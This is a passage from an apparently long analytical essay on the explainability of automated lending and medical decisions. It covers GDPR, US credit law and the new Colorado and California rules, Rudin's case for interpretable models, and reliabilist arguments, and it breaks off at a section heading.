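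In May 2025 the bureau withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other guidance documents. The statute and Regulation B did not change, so a lender must still give accurate reasons, whatever model it uses. But the bureau no longer officially states that a lender must avoid models it can't explain, or that it must validate its post hoc explanations. Lenders might now be more willing to risk using unchecked attributions, although a court could read the statute as strictly as the bureau did.

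### Colorado and California from January 2027

Colorado passed a law in May 2026 that covers decisions about education, employment, housing, insurance, health care and public services as well as lending, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). When software materially influences such a decision and the outcome is bad for the affected person, the decision-maker has 30 days to describe the software's role in plain language. That person can then ask for the personal data, correct factual errors and request human review. The act creates no new right to sue. The attorney general enforces it, and until 2030 must give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix seems possible.

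The duties begin on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must write detailed rules by then. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the duties. The first draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), appeared in August. Under this draft, a decision-maker must give specific principal reasons, such as "credit score and length of employment", rather than refer to internal standards. If a score was a principal reason, the notice must include the score and identify the data behind it. Companies may withhold trade secrets but must tell the person when they do.

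The August draft is strictest about black-box models. A decision-maker that can't accurately explain the principal reasons for the software's influence would breach the disclosure duty. This resembles the position the federal bureau had abandoned a year earlier, and extends it to landlords, schools and insurers. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions*, a law firm's note for employers, concludes that employers won't be able to use a tool for employment decisions in Colorado if its vendor can't produce the principal reasons behind an individual output.

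The department revised the draft in October, but businesses still object to parts of it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) opposes a provision that would let people obtain their scores and the software's recommendations on request. He argues that competitors or fraudsters could use scores to reverse-engineer a model. One applicant's score reveals very little about a bank's model, so the risk would come from someone who collected a great many scores.

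California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's act, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. Californians will be able to ask what the system was for, how it processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. But the rules apply only to fairly large or data-intensive businesses, and only when software substantially replaces human judgment. A business falls outside them if a reviewer understands the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules cover lending, but California's privacy law exempts personal information that financial institutions handle under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, so most bank loan files are probably exempt.

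### The refused loan under a scoring model

Suppose the bank's scoring model refuses the applicant without any member of staff looking at her file. The bank's legal obligations to her would depend on where she lives.

| Law | What the bank would owe the applicant |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | On request, an account of which data the model used and how they led to the refusal. The bank could tell her that she scored 0.61, that it lends above 0.72, and that debts of 4,000 would have raised her score to 0.75. |
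| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | On request, a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give her side, and a review by a person. |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably nothing more, since the two laws above already entitle her to an explanation. |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A notice with the principal reasons, such as high debts and a short time in her job, or a notice that she may ask for them. |
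| Colorado's act, under the August draft | The federal notice, plus a way to find out who developed the model and what data it used, and instructions for correcting errors and requesting human review. |
| California's rules | Probably nothing, because of the exemption for financial data. |

The federal American notice could mislead her even if it were accurate. It would give her time in the job as a reason, so she might decide to wait, although a longer record alone would not get her the loan. Regulation B does not require the bank to tell her this. The counterfactual that the Court of Justice suggested would point her to her debts instead. But the American bank must write to every applicant it refuses, while the GDPR right of access helps only people who know to ask. The Consumer Credit Directive reduces that difference by requiring lenders to tell refused applicants about the automated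 processing and their right to have a human assess the case.

If the bank's debt figure were out of date, she could correct it under the GDPR or Colorado's act. Colorado's right to correction does not cover predictions and scores, so she could not demand a correction of the score itself and would need the human review to get the bank to reconsider.

None of these laws clearly requires the bank to justify its threshold or explain why it treats a short time in a job as a sign of risk. Vredenburgh's normative explanation would include the reasons for the rule. The "principles" that the Court of Justice says companies must describe might include the threshold, but the judgment concerns how a company applied its principles to someone's data and does not require the company to justify them.

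### When a language model writes the memo

Suppose that a language model reads the file and writes a memo recommending refusal, and a loan officer reads the memo and refuses the loan. Under the GDPR, the officer's part in the decision matters. If she signs whatever the model recommends, the decision is probably still solely automated in substance. If she studies the file and makes up her own mind, Article 22 no longer applies, and the applicant loses her strongest claim to an explanation under Article 15. If the officer's role falls somewhere in between, the applicant could cite *SCHUFA* and argue that the officer drew strongly on the memo. But that judgment concerned a numerical score from an outside agency, and a court would have to extend it to a recommendation written inside the bank. The Consumer Credit Directive avoids this problem because the credit assessment involved automated processing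 in all three cases.

The bank would then have to work out what to tell her. It could easily describe the procedure, including what went into the file, what instructions the model received and who reviewed the memo. The logic is harder to explain, because the language model has no fixed threshold or list of factors. The bank could copy the memo's two reasons into a letter. But if the standard is the one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which concerns the principles "actually applied", the letter would be adequate only if those reasons produced the recommendation. The bank could partly test this by running the model several times on the same file with lower debts and recording how often the recommendation changes.

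American credit law is easier for the bank to satisfy when a person makes the decision. The commentary on Regulation B then requires reasons that relate to what that person actually reviewed in the applicant's record. An officer who checked the debts and refused the loan because of them can truthfully give debts as the reason, whatever led the language model to the same conclusion. An officer who signed without checking can only repeat the memo's reasons, which the bank cannot be sure are accurate.

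Colorado's act does not exempt the bank just because an officer was involved. It exempts clerical uses of software, such as a program that only copied her debts into a form, but a memo that recommends refusal goes further. Under the October draft, the state would presume that the memo materially influenced the decision if it concerned the applicant, the officer reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since a competent officer will often agree with an accurate tool. He is right that agreement alone proves little, but the bank can rebut the presumption by showing that the officer independently reviewed substantial information, and it is much better placed than the applicant to produce that evidence.

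Banks often buy such software from a company that built it on another company's language model. The August draft would require the seller to pass on whatever documentation it can obtain from the model's developer. The documentation should include instructions for determining the main factors behind an output, but only "as appropriate". If the developer has no reliable way to determine these factors, the bank will have to run its own tests or have its officers make decisions for reasons they can state themselves.

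## The view that high-stakes decisions should use only interpretable models

The laws in the previous section let a bank keep a black-box model as long as it can explain the results well enough. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks the bank should instead replace the model with an interpretable one. Her best-known statement of this view, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), concerns decisions such as bail, medical treatment and lending, where a single mistake can do someone serious harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) states the rule most firmly, saying that nobody should use a black box for such decisions "unless absolutely necessary" and that it is unclear whether using one is ever necessary.

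### Why a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin mainly objects to building a second, simpler model that imitates the black box and calling it an explanation. If the imitation were perfect, the bank could discard the black box and use the imitation to make its decisions. Otherwise, the imitation misdescribes the black box for at least some applicants. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time is wrong about one applicant in ten, and nobody reading a particular explanation can tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

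A model that imitates another may use different information, even if it always gives the same answers. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS, the secret reoffending score. Its model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate a score that doesn't.

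This argument is a serious problem for Vredenburgh's proposal to use a complex model to make decisions and simpler rules to explain them. It has less force against counterfactuals, because the bank finds them by running the black box itself. Rudin objects that counterfactuals are incomplete. Any of several changes would usually reverse a refusal, and the bank doesn't know whether this applicant would find it easier to pay off debts or to find a better-paid job.

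She also points to practical problems with complicated, secret models. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to account for that themselves, and many may not know that the score leaves it out. The score also requires more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1 percent of them, more than half of all questionnaires will contain an error.

### Why a simple model may be just as accurate

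The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set contains every model f that satisfies

loss(f) ≤ loss(f*) + ε

where the loss measures how badly a model predicts, f* is the best model available, and ε is the extra loss people are willing to accept.

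*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues that if the Rashomon set (the accurate models for a given problem) is large, it probably contains a simple model. The argument treats all possible models as points in a space, with similar models close together. Under certain assumptions, every region above a certain size contains at least one simple model, so if the accurate models fill a region that large, at least one of them must be simple.

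*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why the set of models that perform about equally well should be large for a problem like lending. Two borrowers can have identical files, yet one falls ill and defaults, which no model could have predicted from the files. Such noise makes complex models prone to learning chance patterns in the data, so analysts use simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of those perform about equally well.

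A simple, accurate model may not exist for a particular data set. According to a rule of thumb in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), if several very different algorithms all score about the same on the data, a simple model that does as well probably exists.

### A points card for the refused loan

The bank in the loan example could use a card that starts every applicant at 80 points, subtracts 10 for debts over 10,000, and subtracts 5 for less than two years in the job. The bank would approve anyone with more than 72 points. The card gives the same decision as the black box in all four situations where the black box's score is known.

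| Debts | Years in job | Black-box score | Points on the card | Decision under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 1 | 0.61 | 80 − 10 − 5 = 65 | Refuse |
| 11,000 | 8 | 0.70 | 80 − 10 = 70 | Refuse |
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.75 | 80 − 5 = 75 | Approve |
| 4,000 | 8 | 0.80 | 80 | Approve |

The refused applicant can see from the card that paying off 1,000 would be enough and that waiting seven years would not. She can compare all the ways to qualify and choose the easiest for her.

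The match shows only that a very simple rule can reproduce these four decisions, as the points card from the first section also does. But the new card approves everyone with debts between 5,000 and 10,000, whom the old card refuses. The new card also gives the refused applicant 65 points where the black box gives her 0.61, because the black box treats heavy debts and a short time in the job as worse together than separately. Both refuse her at the current threshold, but if the bank lowered it to 63, the new card would approve her and the black box would still refuse her.

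The bank wants to predict repayment, and the black box can be wrong about that too. A proper test would fit the card to records of past loans and compare it with the black box on loans that were not used to build either one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, a 2024 paper on the Rashomon effect, adds that simplifying an already chosen model generally reduces accuracy, whereas fitting a simple model to real, noisy outcomes does not.

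Finding the best card is a hard computational problem. RiskSLIM, an algorithm that Rudin helped develop, tries to find whole-number points between −10 and 10 that minimise

average prediction loss + λ × number of factors on the card

where λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up to have one factor fewer. Doctors have long made such cards by hand, and one of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding factors. RiskSLIM can solve problems with a moderate number of factors within minutes.

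### What simplicity costs in accuracy

The most famous early evidence is a comparison between COMPAS, a secret score for predicting reoffending, and three rules produced by an algorithm called CORELS. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rules and COMPAS had similar error rates, so COMPAS offered no advantage in accuracy. The comparison is weaker evidence about machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. But she cites other studies in which standard machine learning was no better than interpretable models at predicting reoffending.

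For lending, Rudin relies on a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Her team instead submitted an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each factor, and won a prize. She reports that black boxes did no better on the data. According to *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), an account of her keynote to the professional society INFORMS, published by the society, even scoring systems that fit on one slide matched the black boxes.

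More recent tests on credit data have found a gap in accuracy between interpretable and black-box models. They usually measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A score of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, Georgantas and Richiardi (2026) tested a new method for building points cards on HELOC, the data from FICO's competition. Their cards scored 0.776, against 0.801 for XGBoost, a popular black-box method, and 0.789 for logistic regression, a standard method that gives each factor a fixed weight. On three medical yes-or-no tasks, the cards trailed XGBoost by only 0.003 to 0.015. They did not tune the cards as carefully as XGBoost, so better tuning might close some of the gap. Rudin similarly attributes earlier disappointing results to the algorithms used to search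 for simple models, rather than to simple models themselves.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. TabPFN-3, a large model trained in advance on many other tables, ranked borrowers best, with an average AUC of 0.764. CatBoost, an older kind of black-box model, reached 0.750 and logistic regression 0.715. In every hundred pairs of one defaulter and one borrower who repaid, TabPFN-3 would therefore rank about five more correctly than logistic regression, a difference that would matter to a lender. But the 33 methods included no optimised points cards or modern additive models, so the result shows what a bank gives up by using the usual simple model, which may not be the best one. TabPFN-3 also underestimated the average default rate in all 14 data sets, while logistic regression got it almost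 exactly right on average. Banks can correct for this.

Outside lending, the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model varies greatly from one data set to the next. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results as F1 scores, on which 1 is perfect. On one data set, XGBoost scored 0.716 and logistic regression 0.701. On another, XGBoost scored 0.974 and logistic regression 0.358, but a decision tree scored 0.932. The type of simple model clearly matters, and there is no reliable way to pick it in advance, so a bank that finds one simple model inaccurate can't conclude that the others are too. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets and found no consistent winner at sorting cases into two classes. They also found that methods designed to keep models small took much longer to train.

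Some researchers accept the performance gap between interpretable models and black boxes. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model, and concluded that keeping the black box and adding explanations works well. Others have nearly closed the gap with hybrid models. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, use a large pretrained model to find past cases similar to the new one, then fit a short weighted sum that makes the prediction. Over 386 evaluations, this was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the pretrained model alone.

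Such a hybrid could give the refused applicant an exact list of what each factor contributed to her score. But the bank would in effect have a separate scorecard for every applicant, and nobody could follow how the large model chose the similar cases. If she paid off some of her debts, the model might compare her with different borrowers and give her factors new weights, so she couldn't safely use the list to plan, even though it was accurate.

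Interpretable models are harder to build for images, because a single pixel means nothing to a person. Rudin's group built networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. For example, a network might count a bird's throat as evidence that it is a clay-colored sparrow because it resembles the throat of a known one. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. More recently, her team found that a black box for predicting breast cancer from mammograms relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast. INFORMS reports that a much simpler model built around this asymmetry did nearly as well.

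### Language models as assistants to an interpretable model

On Rudin's view, a bank should not let a language model recommend refusing a loan, even if its memo sounds sensible, because the model is also a black box. But she accepts black boxes as research tools, for example to find out how accurate a simple model could be. By the same logic, a language model could suggest rules for a points card. The bank would test the rules on past loans and finalize them before using the card. It would not matter where the rules came from, because the language model would have no part in the actual decisions.

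A language model could also extract inputs. Suppose the applicant submits a letter from her employer. The model records whether her job is permanent, and the card turns that answer into points. This resembles a concept bottleneck, a design in which one part of a system translates raw material into concepts people understand and a simple second part predicts from those concepts alone. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this design often reduces accuracy, because the chosen concepts may leave out something relevant to the prediction.

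The questions the bank asks the language model limit how transparent the arrangement can be. A loan officer can check "permanent job: yes" against the letter in seconds. If the bank instead asked whether the applicant seemed reliable, the answer would be an opaque judgment of her, and putting it on a neat card would hide that opacity from the card's readers.

### Language models built to be easier to read

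Other researchers are trying to make language models themselves interpretable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on computer code while forcing most of their weights, which set the strength of internal connections, to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was not zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then looked for the smallest part of each model, or circuit, that could perform it. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

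One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 parts and 9 connections. Early in the network, one part detects a quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. A later part copies that information to the end of the text. Across the tasks, the circuits worked when the researchers switched off the rest of the network, and the models did badly when the researchers removed only the circuits. For a task about nested lists, they understood the circuit well enough to correctly predict that very long lists would cause errors.

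This comes much closer than a written memo to showing what a model did, but no bank could draft credit memos with a sparse model today. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Interpreting each of three circuits also took about a day of a researcher's work. Larger sparse models offer a better combination of ability and readability, but according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, it is still difficult to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

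Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, took an approach that needs less computing power. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept bottleneck just before its output. The score for each possible next word is the exact sum of contributions from named concepts in a library of over 33,000, plus a remainder for whatever the concepts don't capture. On average, its benchmark results were within about 10 percent of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times more computing power. In separate experiments with smaller models, adding the concept layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale.

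If Steerling-8B wrote the memo, the bank could see which concepts made it more likely to write "refuse". This makes the model more interpretable than its rivals. But the bank couldn't follow the whole process, as it could with the points card, because the model gets from the loan file to those concepts through a conventional network of billions of weights.

### When no simple model is accurate enough

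The main objection to Rudin's view is that some tasks may have no simple, accurate model. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mostly on combinations of many factors, although they remain competitive on tables of data, especially small ones. If a hospital's black-box model detects more cancers than any model its doctors could understand, more patients would die if the hospital insisted on the simpler model.

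Rudin accepts that such a task could exist but says she has never come across a high-stakes one, despite working on many problems in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. She adds that people can improve a model they understand. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. Because the team could read the models, they found faults in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm did.

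Her experience is good evidence about tables with meaningful columns, such as loan files, but weaker evidence about images and text. Her reply for images and text depends on what she calls a broad definition of interpretability, adapted to each field. People can see which pictures her bird network compares, but a neural network learned what counts as similar. If such a network counts as interpretable, few tasks will lack an accurate interpretable model, but people will learn much less from one than from a points card.

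Rudin doubts that companies will switch voluntarily, since they can't charge much for a model made of three short rules. She suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The law's effect would depend on what counts as equal. On the averages that Baesens and colleagues report, logistic regression would count as equal to the best black box if the tolerance were 0.05 in AUC, but even CatBoost would not if it were 0.01. The mathematics of Rashomon sets can't determine the right tolerance, because that depends on how many extra wrong refusals and bad loans are worth accepting for a model that people can check.

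She also offers a weaker proposal, which would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. The bank would have to publish the results of its best points card alongside those of its black box. Even people who reject a ban could support this, because it would show whether the bank gained anything by using a model its applicants can't follow.

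## The view that tested reliability matters more than explanation

Several philosophers, most of them writing about medicine, think that a high-stakes decision sometimes forces a choice between accuracy and a model people can follow, and that accuracy should then take priority. They would allow a hospital or a bank to use a system that nobody can explain, provided it has tested the system thoroughly for the task at hand. Rudin doubts that high-stakes decisions ever force this choice.

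### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known version of this argument in 2019. People expect experts to explain their recommendations, which London thinks is reasonable in a field like structural engineering, where engineers understand the forces acting on a bridge. Doctors understand much less about the causes they deal with. Evidence that the drugs helped was enough for them to prescribe aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and to use lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

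Convincing theories have sometimes led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because more people in the treated group were getting cancer and dying.

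London concludes that good test results deserve more trust than a plausible explanation of why something should work. He adds that a doctor's judgment about how age or other illnesses will affect a treatment is often opaque too, and harder to test than software. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence of some benefit that makes up for the lost accuracy.

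He would restrict each AI system to the tasks on which it has proved accurate, much as regulators approve a drug for named conditions. He would also require hospitals to compare it with standard care in trials that measure patient outcomes, and to keep auditing it afterwards.

*Accuracy is not all you need!* traces this reasoning to the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a procedure can be just if it leads to the right result often enough. A criminal trial can be just in this sense even though some trials convict innocent people.

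The comparison with aspirin has limits. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out that aspirin always works in the same way, while many algorithms change as they receive new data, and that how aspirin works is a fact of nature, while how an algorithm works depends on people. I think the second difference matters more, because a bank can choose an interpretable model, such as a points card, whereas doctors had no version of aspirin with a known mechanism to choose. London's argument therefore supports a black box only where tests show that it beats the best interpretable model, and Rudin disputes that black boxes do.

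In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the charge that prioritising interpretability over accuracy is a "lethal prejudice". They note that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and patients do not benefit from the black box's extra accuracy if clinicians do not use it.

### Trusting a process nobody can follow

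Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that it could be rational to believe an output without knowing how the system produced it. Under their theory, computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They imagine a black box called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. The medical staff can't follow the calculation, but they are justified in trusting a dose because the system is reliable.

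They also argue that explanations alone aren't enough. If the hospital adds a second program to show which factors determined the dose, the staff need a reason to believe that it describes the first one correctly, and they may not be able to follow the second program either. Rudin makes a similar complaint about models that imitate a black box. A points card avoids this problem because it doesn't need a second program to explain it.

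To decide whether a system is reliable, Durán and Jongsma look at four kinds of evidence:

- its results agree with known solutions and with experimental data;
- they reflect core features of the problem rather than quirks of the model;
- earlier uses of the system succeeded;
- experts in the field endorse it.

They later described this list as open-ended. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they accept that the list could also include a measure of the system's uncertainty. They also expect physicians to be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the input data are good.

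High accuracy on a test is not enough to make an algorithm reliable, Durán (2025) argues in *Beyond transparency: computational reliabilism as an externalist epistemology of algorithms*. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photos to tell criminals from non-criminals. It reached an AUC of 0.954, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen criminal's photo above a randomly chosen non-criminal's about 95 percent of the time. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that it had not just memorised the photos. Durán still considers it unreliable, because nobody has good grounds for inferring from a face that someone is a criminal. He could judge this from what the network took as input and what it was meant to predict, without knowing how it computed the answer.

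Even a reliable prediction does not determine what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups can accept the prediction and put safety first. In the loan example, 0.61 could likewise be an excellent estimate of the applicant's chance of repaying, but the bank would still have to defend its choice to lend only above 0.72.

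### How to show that a system is reliable

Developers usually start with a held-out test. They set aside some cases with known outcomes, build the model on the rest, and count its mistakes on the cases they set aside. Huang and Grote say the result is a good guide to future performance under two conditions. The test set must be large enough, and the cases the system is used on must come from the same distribution as the test cases, meaning they have the same mix of features and outcomes.

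For a simple error rate, the effect of size is easy to calculate:

margin of error ≈ 2 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of wrong predictions and n is the number of test cases. Suppose the bank's model is wrong about 10 percent of 2,000 past loans. The margin is about 1.3 percentage points, which is quite precise. But if only 40 of those borrowers had been in their jobs for less than two years, and the model was wrong about 10 percent of them too, the margin for that group would be about 9.5 points. The bank could not say whether the model worked as well for people like the refused applicant as for everyone else.

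Results by subgroup matter for fairness as well as accuracy. According to *Accuracy is not all you need!*, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that the distribution of outcomes is enough to identify bias, without examining how the model works. But the bank needs to know who belongs to which group and have enough cases from each.

A system that passes these tests in one place may fail in another. Durán and Jongsma mention Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A hospital therefore needs a trial with its own staff and patients. Ideally, the hospital would randomly choose which patients' doctors use the system and compare the two groups' outcomes.

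The bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its records may contain few or no loans to applicants who scored around 0.61, so high accuracy on past loans can't show that it was right to refuse her. To find out, it would have to lend to a random sample of people below its threshold and accept some losses.

Once the system is in use, the decision-maker has to watch for drift, a change over time that makes the model less accurate. For example, if a bank's model gives borrowers an 80% chance of repaying, about 80 of every 100 should repay. If only 70 do, something has changed, but the bank may take years to notice because loans take time to go bad.

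People affected by a model's decisions can't test its reliability themselves. Huang and Grote hold that developers and decision-makers must show that a model is reliable, and that the public is entitled to assurance that competent experts have checked it. One way to provide this assurance is a model card, a short document that reports how a model performs and which value judgments went into it. But a duty to test protects people only if institutions carry it out, and most firms in the Cambridge survey did not monitor their models for bias.

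### When test results fail to carry over

Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, and the algorithm correctly treats their postcode as a warning sign when a scan is unclear. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the algorithm still uses the postcode, so surgeons remove tumours that would never have caused harm. The mistake is hard to spot because a patient who recovers from an unnecessary operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials would reveal it, not the evidence Durán and Jongsma rely on.

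A model can also be accurate and still dangerous. In a case that London discusses, Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Asthmatics did die less often in the data, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the score to decide who needed intensive care, it might have sent home the patients who needed it most. A held-out test would not have exposed the danger, since the test patients had received the same special care. Caruana and colleagues preferred a transparent model that was less accurate but that they could correct.

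London instead concludes that the mistake would have been to use the network, which predicted who dies under current practice, to answer a different question. He would prevent this by validating each system for the exact decision it is meant to support. I think this is right in principle, but it relies on someone noticing that the two questions differ. People reading a transparent model can see the strange rule about asthma even if nobody thought to look for it.

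The measured outcome may also be a poor substitute for the one that matters. Huang and Grote give the example of health costs, which may not accurately reflect how much care people need. A model could predict costs almost perfectly and still direct help to the wrong patients. Asking what the developers trained the model to predict would reveal this more directly than a better accuracy score or a list of influential inputs.

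Huang and Grote report that some developers use explanations to catch such failures, while others regard them as a sanity check and think it more efficient to prepare the data better or to detect cases unlike those in training. The examples above suggest that how useful explanations are depends on the fault. Software that flags unusual cases would help if a hospital began treating children with a model trained on adults. It would miss the closed factory, because the patients' files would look the same as before. A faithful explanation that named the postcode could alert a local doctor who knew about the closure. Rudin's team had a similar experience with New York's electrical grid, where reading the models led them to errors in the data. These are individual cases, two of them invented, so they show that explanations can catch faults that other checks miss, but not how often.

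### The Microsoft diagnosis study

A study that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 shows how much accuracy could be at stake. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes how the company's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Within the system, several AI "doctors" propose, debate and check diagnoses before settling on an answer, weighing each test's likely value against its cost.

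Park (2026) reports the main results for the Korean news site iNews24. The 304 hardest cases had appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the others came from American emergency departments.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard published cases | 83% correct | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| Emergency cases | 80% correct | 47% |

By the formula above, the margin of error on 83 percent of 304 cases is about 4 points, so luck can't explain the gap. If the gap held for real patients, the system would correctly diagnose 47 more in every 100 such cases than a generalist with reference materials. A hospital would need a very good reason to refuse to use the system until somebody could explain it.

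EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not measure what happens to patients. A correct diagnosis helps only if a treatment exists and the patient gets it in time. A published case is also tidier than a real one, because a doctor has already examined the patient and recorded the findings, while real patients forget symptoms or describe them badly. Many real patients also have nothing serious, and a test of very hard cases shows little about how often a system would look for a rare disease in someone with a cold.

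The physicians may also have been the wrong comparison. Park reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that hospitals send such difficult cases to specialists or teams, whereas the study's physicians were internists and general practitioners. This objection applies less to the emergency cases, where the system also did much better. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the kind of trial London asks for.

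Even so, the system got roughly 50 of the 304 hard cases wrong, and a doctor cannot tell which ones from its overall score. This matters less if the doctor can check the diagnosis, for example with a biopsy, than if the hospital acts on it automatically. Similarly, in a 2025 review of the debate in medicine, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explanations. Having a doctor review the diagnosis does not guarantee good results, since people sometimes reject correct advice and accept wrong advice.

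### Whether a right to an explanation would add anything

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg argue that people usually have no right to an explanation of how decisions about them are made. They consider three versions of this right. The first is a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. The second rests on public reason, the idea that those in power must justify their rules by principles citizens can share. The third is a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole decision-making system, close to the one Vredenburgh defends. They contend that these rights are superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what their defenders care about.

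The loan example shows how each of these charges could be true. If the bank's records include debts that the applicant has paid off, she can see her file and have the mistake corrected without needing an explanation. If the model combines thousands of inputs, a complete and accurate account of its decision may be impossible. If she suspects that the bank treats older applicants unfairly, statistics on all its decisions would be better evidence than a letter explaining her own.

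Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision. Suppose a loan applicant's file is correct, but the bank's software reads her debts in the wrong currency. She would find no error in the file, and if the fault affected only a few applicants, the model's overall accuracy would barely change. An explanation that stated the debt figure the model had used would expose the fault. Karlan and Kugelberg think such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right to an explanation. Their rarity is hard to verify, because when decisions come without explanations, nobody can count the errors that only an explanation would have revealed.

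Robodebt, the Australian welfare system that averaged people's yearly income, is evidence for both sides. Officials who compared a sample of its demands with payslips would have found the fault without explaining anything. Claimants could not run that check across the system, but knowing the method helped them challenge their own debts. Testing also does not help people seek recourse, because even if the bank's model were perfectly accurate, the applicant could not learn from its test results what to change.

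### Whether machines face a double standard

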